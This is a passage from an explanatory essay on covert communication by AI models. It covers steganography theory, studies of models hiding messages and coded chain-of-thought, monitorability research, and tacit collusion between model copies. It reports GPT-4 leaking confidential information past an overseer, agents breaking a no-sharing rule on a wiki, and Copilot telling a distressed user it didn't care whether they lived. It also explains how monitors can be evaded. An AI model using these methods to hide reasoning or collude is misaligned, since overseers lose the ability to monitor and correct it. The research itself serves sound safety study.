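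The Business Standard's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'* offers some evidence against a plan to get round the restrictions. Bing suggested that the reporter ask, "How do you feel about being a search engine?", but declined to continue when the reporter clicked on the suggestion. Whatever produced that question did not account for what the restrictions would block, as such a plan probably would have. However, this was a different conversation, and the restrictions may have worked differently in the two cases.

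Settling the matter would have required many conversations with the same version of Bing, some with the filter on and some with it off. If the model used the suggestion buttons to get past the filter, it should have written in its own voice there mainly after the filter had removed an answer. If a fault put the text in the wrong place, stray messages should have appeared in other conversations too, or the suggestions should have matched the removed answer word for word.

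### How people read emoji and punctuation

Users can convey meaning to a model in a few characters. Kumar and Jaidka (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied what they call electronic nonverbal cues, written substitutes for gesture, facial expression and tone of voice. These cues include emoji, capitals, repeated punctuation, stretched words such as "heyyyy" and stage directions such as "\*hugs\*".

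Kumar and Jaidka used posts from Vent, a social network where authors label each post with their own emotion, so they could check readers' guesses against those labels. They showed 513 X users 32 posts each. Half of the posts were sarcastic and half literal, and the researchers had removed the cues from half of each group. On average, readers correctly identified the emotion in 1.32 more of the eight literal posts when the cues were left in, and in 0.92 more of the eight sarcastic posts.

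The evidence for a gain on sarcastic posts is mixed, because the gain did not appear in a regression that allowed for differences between readers and between emotions. In the same regression, sarcasm cut the odds of a correct reading by about 72%. The cues also did not make readers more confident, as readers chose "uncertain" about as often with the cues as without them.

Discussions with 25 other participants help explain why the same feature can suggest either sincerity or sarcasm. In one post, a row of heart-eyed emoji came before a message in capitals thanking FedEx for a record player. One participant thought the extra emoji showed strong emotion, while another would use that many mainly to be sarcastic. Participants agreed that too much emphasis suggests irony, but they did not agree on how much is too much.

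Participants also drew conclusions from missing cues. In a post about seeing "the guy you like" talk to another girl, they ruled out anger because there were no capitals or exclamation marks, and settled on disappointment or resignation. When the cues and the words did not clearly match, participants tended to read a post more negatively than its author had labelled it. Some suspected concealed distress, while others thought the author was fishing for compliments.

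The study tested human readers, so it does not measure how well language models do. But models learn from text in which people use and interpret these cues, so they may well pick up the same ambiguities and pessimism.

Missing cues, like the missing greeting in the prisoner's letter, are probably harder for a model to notice than for a friend who knows what to expect. If someone who always writes "heyyy!!" sends "hi." one morning, a friend may notice at once. A model in a new conversation has only a general idea of how people write, so it can miss that change, or read coldness into "hi." from someone who always writes it. Stored memories could give it a baseline for each user. The farewell that mentioned 900 uses of "CHAT" suggests that ChatGPT has some access to such habits, if the count was real, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT would notice if one stopped.

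A model can also take a code literally. A user who writes that someone tried her mascara without asking may be talking about cosmetics, or she may be describing an assault in the language of the TikTok trend. The model may have little besides that sentence to tell which she means.

### Signs of distress

Misreading a cue does the most harm when the cue is a sign of distress. One post in Kumar and Jaidka's discussions read "uhhh... all my friends hate me... haha kill me". Some participants speculated that the author was half bragging. The "haha" might mark a joke, or the author might have found it hard to say this seriously. In the experiment, the cues helped readers less with sadness than with happiness, surprise or fear, since sad posts usually make the feeling clear in words. People who hide their sadness behind a joke don't give readers those clear words.

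Models can also make the opposite mistake. In one conversation that Mowshowitz describes, Bing falsely insisted that the user had written "I have no friends and no purpose in life", and would not back down.

Sometimes a model fails to meet a user's need even when the user states it openly. Fortune (2024) reports an exchange that a user of Microsoft's Copilot shared on Reddit. The user, who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder, asked Copilot not to use emoji because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, and did it three more times. It then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died.

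Those emoji more likely came from Copilot's strong tendency to use emoji, which the request failed to override, than from deliberate cruelty. Once the context contained both the plea and the repeated emoji, a character who meant to cause pain was a plausible way to continue the text. On this explanation, the malice appeared only after the first emoji, as part of a story that made sense of it, though that would have been no comfort to a user who was really in distress.

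Since neither kind of error will disappear, it matters how a model should respond when it is unsure. Suppose the chance that a message conceals distress is p. Let M be the cost of missing real distress, and F the cost of asking someone who is fine whether they are all right. Asking is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary question, another invented figure, the model should ask whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. A cue can therefore justify asking even when it is far too weak to show that someone is in distress, and the reply may make clear whether they are. At the threshold, the model would ask 50 people who are fine for every one who isn't, so it needs a question that those 50 won't mind.

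## Hiding a message in ordinary text: theory and measured ability

Anyone who reads a conversation can see a user offer a chatbot a code word, whereas a sender who uses steganography doesn't want the observer to suspect a code at all. Whether that works depends on what other texts look like. A prisoner's letter about soup stands out if prisoners normally write about their families and lawyers, but not if they often write about soup.

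### Matching innocent text

The *cover distribution* consists of the probabilities with which innocent texts would occur in the same situation. Texts that hide messages have a distribution of their own, because the message sometimes leads the sender to choose a different phrase. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured the security of a scheme by how close these two distributions are. His measure is the *relative entropy*

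D = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. P(x) is the probability that an innocent sender writes x, and Q(x) is the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. Cachin called a scheme perfectly secure if D is zero.

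Suppose innocent emails open with "Hi" half the time and "Hello" the other half. A sender who signals through the greeting writes "Hi" 55% of the time and changes nothing else. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.005 nats. If the sender always wrote "Hi", D would be infinite, because a "Hello" would prove an email innocent.

Cachin used D to limit how well any observer can detect hidden messages. For example, an observer who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction e^(−D) of the hidden messages, which is 99.5% when D is 0.005.

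The cover distribution also depends on circumstances that everyone knows, such as the news or the weather, and Cachin's second definition allows for this. A prisoner whose code is a remark about the cold may mention the cold as often over the year as other prisoners do, but he will still give himself away if he mentions it in July.

Cachin warned that the value of a security proof depends on how accurately it describes innocent messages. For example, an encrypted message looks exactly like a string of random bits, so it is perfectly hidden among other random strings, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random strings.

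A language model computes a probability for every token, but these probabilities do not by themselves solve this problem for the observer, because they apply only to one version of the model and one context. If training has taught the model to signal, its probabilities already include the signal, so the observer needs a comparable model without that training. The observer must also allow for harmless variation, such as the effect of server load on how the Qwen3 model worded Feynman's birthplace.

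### Observers with limited computing power

Cachin's limits hold even for an observer who can carry out any calculation. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, asked what an observer could discover in a reasonable amount of time. They defined security through a game. The observer may look at as many innocent texts as it likes, and then submits messages of its own choosing to a machine. The machine either hides these messages in text or ignores them and returns innocent text of the same length. The observer has to work out which of the two it is doing. Its *advantage* is

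|P(observer answers "hidden" when messages are hidden) − P(observer answers "hidden" when the text is innocent)|

A scheme is secure in this sense if any observer gets at most a tiny advantage within set limits on running time, number of queries and total message length. The two distributions may differ, as long as no feasible computation can reveal the difference.

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography assumes that they do. In theory, then, a sender can hide messages in text so well that no practical test reveals them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* counts 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 countermeasures, and describes a shift towards methods with security proofs.

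A real sender may not meet the conditions of the proof. The sender and receiver need a shared secret key, and every block of text must be unpredictable enough that no option for it has a probability of one half or more. The word after "So long and thanks for" just meets this second condition, because the most likely continuation has a probability of 0.44. The choice between the two versions of Feynman's birthplace fails it, because one version has a probability far above one half.

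The sender must also draw independent samples of what it would have written innocently. Hopper and colleagues doubted that a human could do this, and they warned that a real warden would exploit any failure. A program that runs a language model can draw such samples easily. A model that is simply writing its answer has to imitate the sampling internally, which is much harder.

### How many messages an observer needs

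Small cues usually change the distribution only slightly, and D determines how long it takes to notice the change. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) shows this for radio signals hidden in noise, but the argument applies equally to text.

Let the detection rate be the share of covert senders that an observer catches, and the false-alarm rate the share of innocent senders that it accuses. The observer wants the largest possible gap between the two. The best it can do is to flag exactly those texts that a covert sender is more likely to write than an innocent one. The gap then equals the *total variation distance*

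V = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For a single email greeting, V is ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. An observer who flags every "Hi" catches 55% of covert senders but also accuses 50% of innocent ones.

V is awkward to calculate for a long series of messages. Two standard results get round this. Pinsker's inequality states that V is at most √(D/2), and the relative entropy of n independent messages is n times that of one message. Together they give

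detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(nD/2)

With D = 0.005 and one message, the right-hand side is 0.05, which matches the greeting example. With 100 messages, it rises to √(100 × 0.005 / 2) = 0.5. A detector that catches 55% of covert senders at a false-alarm rate of 5% has a gap of 0.5, so it needs at least 100 messages from each sender.

It may need many more, because the bound is only a ceiling. In the greeting example, the best test is to count how often each sender writes "Hi". Here is how that test performs if the observer accepts false alarms for 5% of innocent senders:

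| Messages from each sender | Highest detection rate the bound allows | Detection rate of the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | 55% | 26% |
| 300 | 92% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 94% |

So for this cue, the observer needs slightly more than 300 messages to catch 55% of covert senders. The figures also assume that the observer knows both frequencies exactly. A real observer has to estimate them and will do somewhat worse.

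The calculation holds only if the messages are independent. Suppose a sender alternates between "Hi" and "Hello". Each greeting occurs at its normal rate and no single email looks odd, but ten greetings from an innocent sender would alternate perfectly only about once in 500 times. To stay hidden, a sender must match normal patterns across messages as well as the normal frequency of each word.

The longer the correspondence, the less a covert sender can safely hide in each email. For the greeting, the bound is roughly the excess frequency of "Hi" multiplied by √n, where n is the number of emails. Over 100 emails, an excess of 5 percentage points, or five extra uses of "Hi", puts the bound at 0.5. Over 10,000 emails, an excess of only half a point, or 50 extra uses, gives the same bound. The sender can therefore alter only ten times as many greetings in a hundred times as many emails. Bash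 and colleagues proved a general version of this *square root law* for noisy channels. The number of bits that a sender can safely transmit grows only with the square root of n. If the sender exceeds that, either the observer will eventually detect it or the receiver won't be able to decode the message reliably.

The law assumes that hiding a message changes the distribution, but a prearranged cue used once, at its normal frequency, doesn't. Suppose the prisoners agree that a remark about the food means "yes", and the sender is just as likely to make one as any other prisoner would be in the same circumstances. Then D is zero, and so is the bound, whatever the observer's computing power. An observer who flags remarks about food is as likely to accuse an innocent prisoner as a guilty one.

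The signal is hard to detect only if the cue appears about as often as it does in innocent letters. If the prisoners had chosen the word "lantern", and only one innocent letter in 10,000 contained it, the observer could flag that word with few false alarms. A sender who needs to report "yes" every day will also find it hard to keep remarks about food at their usual rate. But when a common phrase is used only once, the evidence has to come from outside the text, such as a record of the agreement or what the receiver does next.

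### Messages that inform only together

*Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026), a paper in economic theory, studies what the receiver does next. In its model, the receiver gets one message from a public source and another from the sender. An observer sees both, and each looks normal by itself. The hidden information is in how the two go together, which only the sender and receiver know.

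One of their examples is a chief executive who issues routine updates and a trader who follows the market news. In a version with invented numbers, a company's prospects are equally likely to be good or bad. The news about it is favourable 70% of the time if the prospects are good and 30% if they are bad. The executive writes 40% of the updates in a formal style and the rest in a chatty one, whatever the prospects, so a reader can't infer anything about the prospects from the style alone.

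But the executive, who knows the prospects and has seen the news, has agreed on a rule with the trader. If the news is wrong, the update is always chatty. If the news is right, the update is formal four times out of seven. So the trader knows the news is right when the update is formal, and that it is equally likely to be right or wrong when the update is chatty. The news by itself carries 0.12 bits about the prospects and the style by itself carries none, but together they carry 0.4 bits.

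Cheng and colleagues call a message *secret* if its distribution doesn't depend on the hidden state, as with the style of the updates. The receiver's behaviour can still reveal that a secret message was sent. They cite Martha Stewart, who sold all her ImClone shares shortly before bad news about the company became public. The timing of the sale drew investigators' attention to a possible tip. Stewart said she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission called that agreement a fabrication.

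Their second requirement is therefore *plausible deniability*. The public message alone must be enough to justify every action the receiver takes. The observer in the model doesn't know the trader's attitude to risk, but does know that she would do nothing without news and that she wants to hold more of a company with better prospects. After favourable news, she can buy heavily if the update is formal and do nothing if it is chatty, because the observer can attribute either choice to the news and her attitude to risk.

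If she sold after favourable news, only hidden information could explain it. Cheng and colleagues prove that when the public message points in one direction, the secret message can strengthen or weaken the response that the public message suggests but can never reverse it. A public message that carries no information would justify no trade. If the public message makes some middling state more likely, it points in no single direction and could justify any action, so plausible deniability imposes no limit.

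An observer can't discover the arrangement from one occasion, because any single combination of news and style could have occurred without it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use could eventually expose it. In the example, the observer would need to record how the company actually fared, as well as the news and the style of each update. Formal updates follow favourable and unfavourable news equally often, so records of news and style alone would show no connection, however long they were. With the outcomes included, the observer would find that the news was right every time a formal update followed. If style had nothing to do with accuracy, the probability that the news was right before all of ten formal updates would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Collecting ten formal updates would take about 25 updates in all.

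The observer may never get that many, because the sender and receiver can agree in advance to change the rule from one occasion to the next. A program that monitors language models by scoring each message separately would face the same difficulty. To find a signal of this kind, it would need a record of what the receiver already knew, what the sender wrote and how things turned out.

### What models can hide when given a code

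The theory describes an ideal sender, and a language model may fall well short of one. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of how well language models can communicate covertly. It tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the separate skills that hidden communication requires.

GPT-4 used one standard code correctly 92% of the time and a simple cipher 54% of the time. Without a tool for running programs, it could not carry out the kind of encryption that some provably secure schemes rely on. Two copies of GPT-4 chose the same simple code about 56% of the time without communicating, but for complex codes the rate was 16%. When Motwani and colleagues tested a sender, a receiver and an overseer together, the hidden message got past the overseer about 26% of the time.

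They concluded that the models of the time were not capable of advanced steganography, and that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk. But the ability had risen sharply with GPT-4. They also found signs that as models improve, hiding messages becomes easier relative to detecting them, even if the overseer is as capable as the senders.

Motwani and colleagues also simulated insider trading. They gave GPT-4 confidential information about companies, told it not to share the information and said an overseer was reading its answers. GPT-4 refused to give advice based on the information until the user supplied background knowledge that the overseer supposedly lacked. It then used that knowledge to disguise the information and pass it on. A human could easily have decoded the result, so the test is better evidence of GPT-4's willingness to pass on secrets than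 of its skill at hiding them.

They also considered an active observer, one that paraphrases every message before delivering it. They proved that even after a perfect paraphrase, the sender can still convey hidden information through the choice of what to say. The wartime censor who reworded the telegram about a father's death changed the wording, but the telegram still mentioned the father, as the sender had chosen. To remove that choice as well, the observer has to change the meaning, which may ruin the message for its honest purpose.

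*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) tested three more recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are smaller and cheaper than their makers' best models. Each model answered ordinary requests, such as one for travel advice, while hiding a short message according to a given rule. It then used the same rule to try to recover the messages from its own answers.

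Studies of this kind usually count how many messages get through, which doesn't show whether a failure came from the writer or the reader. Tailor and colleagues added a program that searched each answer for the message without relying on the models. In 7,200 answers, it found 168 messages that the reader had missed.

The program also reconstructed messages from 706 answers through patterns that the instructions had not specified. Tailor and colleagues identified some of these patterns only after examining the answers, so they risked seeing messages in chance arrangements of words. To check, they applied the same procedures to 1,500 answers paired with unrelated messages and found no matches. Gemini wrote 675 of the 706 answers, Claude 23 and GPT 8.

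The models differed even more as readers. Tailor and colleagues gave all three the same 158 answers, each hiding a message through one of these patterns. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. When they were shown the coded string directly, all three recovered almost every message, so Claude and GPT could decode the strings but struggled to find them in the wording. On another set of texts, explaining where to look raised Claude's score from 5 out of 72 to 57, and GPT's from 16 to 30. A measure called the *steganographic gap* similarly compares a reader who knows the code with one who does not.

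Gemini's high score partly reflects good guessing. Tailor and colleagues changed a single letter of the hidden message in 58 texts and verified that each text now contained the altered version. Gemini still gave the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in only 4. When they replaced the whole message in 49 texts, Gemini gave the new one in 48. It probably treated the altered letter as a typo and corrected it. A sender and receiver could still communicate well this way, but a count of delivered messages would overstate how much the receiver had read from the text.

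These models also made mistakes that a careful sender would avoid. Under one rule, which required a fairly long answer, GPT hid the message as instructed in only 17 of 400 texts, and 337 of the texts were too short. The figures measure only whether messages got through. A delivered message may still be obvious to an observer, for example when the coded string is in plain view.

Models can learn this skill through training. In *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), researchers trained five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to carry a 32-bit secret in their answers, and tested them on new prompts and new secrets. The models' average scores on standard benchmarks fell by 0.8% to 6.4%, which an evaluator might easily overlook. But *probes*, simple detectors that work on a model's internal activations, responded much more strongly to the trained models than to the originals. Cachin's and Hopper's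 limits apply to an observer who has only the text, so someone who can also look inside the model may find a message that is well hidden in the text, at least if they have an unmodified model for comparison.

### Substitute words in penalised reasoning

A model can also develop a code that nobody gave it. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers penalise certain words in a reasoning trace. Developers might do this to stop a model from planning something harmful, but the model may keep planning it and only stop writing about it.

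In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to keep track of a coin through a series of flips. Training rewarded the right final answer and penalized certain words in the model's reasoning that would normally record the coin's state. In the successful runs, the model learned to write one letter for heads and another for tails. The letters differed from run to run, much as either of two arrangements works equally well in Lewis's signalling game.

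Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model used the substitute letters to work out its answer or did the calculation internally. They wrote the first step of the reasoning themselves and always used the same letter, whatever the coin's state. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they started the reasoning in the same way but left out the letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. The model was therefore using the letters as a signal to itself to work out its answer, and reward had selected them for that use.

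In another task, Skaf and colleagues penalised words for multiplication. The model switched to an expression that was not on the list, and did so again each time they extended the list, even after it contained about 70 entries. In a third task, about tracking what different characters knew, the model learned to replace the penalised names with codes. It also replaced names that had never appeared in training, so it had learned a general method as well as particular substitutes.

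Skaf and colleagues call this reasoning steganographic because it helps the model in a way the monitor cannot detect. But their monitor only searched for listed words. By Cachin's measure, the coin code is about as insecure as a scheme can be, because ordinary solutions nearly always mention heads or tails and the coded ones never do. Anyone who compared the new traces with older ones would see the change at once, and could probably guess what the letters meant. The experiment shows that reward can produce a working code, but not that it can produce one a careful reader would miss. However, a monitor used during training would penalise only the codes it detected and leave the others.

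### Control over reasoning traces

Skaf's model needed training to change how it reasoned. A model that could do so at will would be harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this ability in 13 models. It used more than 13,000 tasks, which paired questions from established benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding certain relevant words or writing only in lower case. The models followed the instructions in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their reasoning traces. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking an instruction but still didn't follow it.

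Models seem to control the form of their ordinary answers much better than the form of their reasoning. In Tailor's experiment, three models fully followed one rule about the form of their answers in 52% to 94% of texts, though the models and tasks differed from those in the reasoning tests. This may be because developers train models to follow instructions in their answers but seldom reward the form of the reasoning. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet understand why control over reasoning was so low.

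Larger models had somewhat better control, and control worsened when models reasoned for longer. In one small model, further training on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, reduced control by more than a factor of ten. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them improved their control slightly. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It also noted that following an instruction is only a proxy for the real concern, whether a model with a goal of its own could hide its reasoning.

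In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning traces. The small mathematics model's loss of control was therefore not a general effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI now expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

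The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reached a similar conclusion. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

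According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The March result therefore no longer describes the newest models well. AISI gave no figures for how often models hide their reasoning unprompted in ordinary use, and there is still no measurement of this.

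AISI also tested how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. A model with this ability has less need for a code, because it can complete a sensitive step without including it in the trace. Checking the trace for hidden meanings would not reveal that step.

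## Agreeing on a cue without arranging it

Tailor and colleagues gave their models a rule for hiding messages, and Skaf's model learned its code over many rounds of training. Two models that meet for the first time have neither, but they can still come to share a convention in two ways. Both may pick the same obvious choice, each predicting that the other will find it obvious too, or they may learn from success and failure which reading works. Neither way includes a moment of agreement that an observer could find.

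### Focal points

Suppose a man loses his wife in a department store and they haven't agreed where to meet. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out that the man can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling calls such a choice a focal point.

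Thomas Schelling asked an informal sample of people to coordinate without communicating. When a prize depended on naming the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if each tossed a coin. When asked to meet somebody in New York City with no place or time arranged, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. The choice of station may reflect that the sample came from New Haven, Connecticut.

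A focal point has to be prominent, and it helps if it is also unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. What stands out also depends on who the players are. Schelling notes that only people who know mathematics well would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular area.

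### Two states and two cues

The same reasoning can give a cue its meaning. Suppose a sender knows whether a deal is on or off, and can end an email with "Best wishes" or "Regards". As in Lewis's signalling game, there are two equally good conventions, because either sign-off could mean that the deal is on and the other that it is off. If the sender and receiver each pick a convention by tossing a coin, they pick the same one half the time. The receiver then always reads the sign-off correctly, but always misreads it if they picked different ones.

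A shared expectation improves these odds. Suppose each player independently favours the convention in which the warmer phrase means good news, and picks it with probability q. The chance that they match is

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 0.5 when q is 0.5, and 0.82 when q is 0.9.

Feedback can also lead the players to agree without any shared expectation, while anyone else who reads their emails sees only two polite ways to end them. Both players keep their convention after a success, but after a failure they know that their conventions differ and that exactly one of them should change. If both change, they fail again. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to change, they have an even chance of matching in the next round. The chance that they match after n rounds of feedback is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, or 75% after one round and 97% after four.

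With more states, a failure is less informative. Four states and four messages allow 24 one-to-one conventions, and a wrong guess rules out only one pairing of a message with a state. Simple learning from reward can also get stuck on an imperfect code. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) analyses players who learn as if drawing from urns, with any number of states and messages. Earlier work had proved that such players always reach a perfect code when there are two of each. In larger games, they can instead settle on a code in which one state has two messages and two other states share one. With four states and four messages, such a code succeeds only 75% of the time.

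### How well models find focal points

Two copies of a model can give the same answer out of habit, without trying to match. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated habit from deliberate matching by giving people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, under different rewards. When subjects only had to give a valid answer, every model still agreed with another copy of itself much more often than people agreed with one another. When the reward depended on matching, agreement rose to 72% for copies of a model and 31% for people. So the models matched partly from habit and partly in response to the reward.

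Even when the reward depended on giving different answers, copies of the same model agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did in every version of the task. Ballestero and colleagues also varied whether they told the models that the other player was an identical copy or another person, but this had little effect on how often the models agreed.

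Models can also miss what people find obvious. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions from two earlier experiments with people. The models kept up with people on one set and did clearly worse on the other, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Longer reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option listed, although the researchers had shuffled the options. When the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or outperformed people.

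Focal points can also help models break a rule together. In 2026, researchers reported that agents meant only to read the internet had made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki, mostly to help one another with their tasks. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (*More than Independent*, 2026) built a game on a stripped-down version of that wiki. Copies of a model took a quiz about made-up statistics, and each copy had notes with only some of the answers. The prompt forbade sharing answers. The wiki had no search and no list of pages, so a copy could find another's answer only by guessing the exact title of the page it was on.

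The researchers counted how often a copy used another's page to answer a question missing from its own notes. Averaged over five models, the rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 56% with 128, because with more copies it was more likely that another copy had posted under the title a given copy tried. One model, Qwen3-8B, restated the question as its title 51% of the time. When Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 27B shared a wiki, each tended to use its own titles, and they colluded less than the average of their separate groups.

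The answers were in plain view, so the copies had to coordinate only on where to put them. More capable models did not collude more. Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the prompt contained the rule, but it colluded in 55% of cases when Tan and colleagues removed the rule. Evidently, Opus could find the focal point but followed the rule when it was present.

### A target word in two descriptions

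A cue in the wording of a text requires more than a shared page title, because the receiver has to work out both where to look and what the cue means. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether copies of a model could do this at the first attempt. The sender got two words, such as "vessel" and "hotel", was told which one was the target, and wrote a description of each. The receiver, a separate copy with no memory of the sender's work, saw both words with their descriptions and had to name the target.

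A receiver could score well in such a game without reading any signal, for example because it tends to pick "hotel" and "hotel" is the target. The researchers therefore played each of 300 word pairs twice, once with each word as the target, and kept the descriptions in the same order. They counted a pair as a success only if the receiver was right both times, and they call this measure the *double-pass success rate*. A receiver that always picks the first description, or always picks "hotel", is right once and wrong once, so it scores zero. A receiver that guesses at random is right both times with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%.

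In the open condition, the sender could write anything, and many senders stated which word was the target. In the constrained condition, the sender was told that another model would reject any obvious marker. The filtered score also counts a trial as a failure if that model, GPT-4o mini, flagged the descriptions.

| Model | Open | Constrained | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 96.3% | 91.7% |
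| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.3% | 53.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3% | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.0% | 8.7% | 4.7% |

The measure is strict. If the two attempts at a pair were independent, Gemini 3 Flash's 64% would mean it was right 80% of the time on each attempt. A score near 25% doesn't necessarily mean that a model was guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro often reconsidered its plan until it reached the 2,500-token limit, and each unfinished trial counted as a failure.

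Some of the weaker models succeeded even though the sender followed a faulty plan and the receiver gave a reason for its choice that had nothing to do with that plan. Shirnin and Kudelya suspect that the effort of hiding something changed the style of the target's description and that the receiver picked up on this. Luck could explain individual cases, since a guessing receiver gets a quarter of the pairs right.

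Signals between model families were less reliable. When the researchers paired Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus with one another, the filtered scores ranged from 40% to 83%. All three models scored 100% with their own copies on the same 30 word pairs, but only because the researchers had selected pairs on which all three had already succeeded. Over the full 300 pairs, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored only 36.7% with its own copies. Comparing the mixed scores with 100% therefore exaggerates the effect of changing family, though most of the mixed scores were still well above chance.

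GPT-4o mini was also an easy observer to get past, because it did not know about the game and acted as a casual reader looking for explicit markers. The receiver, however, knew that the descriptions contained a deliberate signal. A few informal attempts without that information produced no successful coordination. The results show that some models can find a shared cue when both sides are looking for one, but they are weak evidence of whether a model would notice one in ordinary text.

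### Learning a code from one bit of feedback

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied the second route, in which two models learn a convention as they interact. In their main game, the sender sees a private value of 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. It then chooses one of four summaries of an inspection report, all of which convey the same uneventful result in different words. The receiver reads the chosen summary and picks a number from 0 to 3. The team scores if the number matches the private value, and both models then learn whether it scored.

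That score is their only feedback. The receiver never sees the private value, even after a mistake, and the sender never sees the guess. The researchers tell the sender to keep the value confidential. They tell both models to maximise the team's score but do not explain how it is calculated. They shuffle the summaries in every round so that position cannot serve as a code. The weights stay fixed, so the models can learn only from the record of earlier rounds in their contexts.

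Two measures separate the sender's part in the result from the receiver's. *Compatibility* is the accuracy that the pair achieves on a fresh private value:

J = (1/K) Σ q(m|s) r(s|m), summed over all values s and messages m

Here K is the number of possible values, q(m|s) is the probability that the sender chooses message m for value s, and r(s|m) is the probability that the receiver guesses s when it reads m. The other measure is the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows exactly how the sender chooses:

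V = (1/K) Σ max q(m|s)

where the maximum is over the values s, and the sum is over the messages m. If the sender ignores the private value, V is 1/4 and no receiver can do better than chance. If it uses one summary for two of the values and another for the other two, V is 1/2. With a different summary for each value, V is 1, but J can still be 0 if the receiver misreads all four. J can never exceed V.

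Dineen and colleagues ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairings of models. They then estimated J with extra rounds that did not enter the models' histories. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% accuracy, and six of the nine pairings did better than the 25% expected by chance. Sol could also learn to read Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but when the two swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess in every final check. A constant guess scores 25% however informative the messages are, so this result can't be used to judge Sol's choice of wording. The researchers left out two pairings with Claude Opus 5 as the receiver because every call to it failed in the final checks.

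Further experiments removed one ingredient at a time, each with its own set of unaltered games for comparison:

| Change | Sender and receiver | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback after round 8 | Sol and Sol | 87.5% | 58.1% |
| No feedback at all | Sonnet and Sol | 64.7% | 25.0% |
| Feedback drawn at random from earlier rounds | Sonnet and Sol | 53.3% | 24.0% |
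| Sender's history erased | Sol and Sol | 94.7% | 38.8% |
| Receiver's history erased | Sol and Sol | 94.7% | 24.7% |

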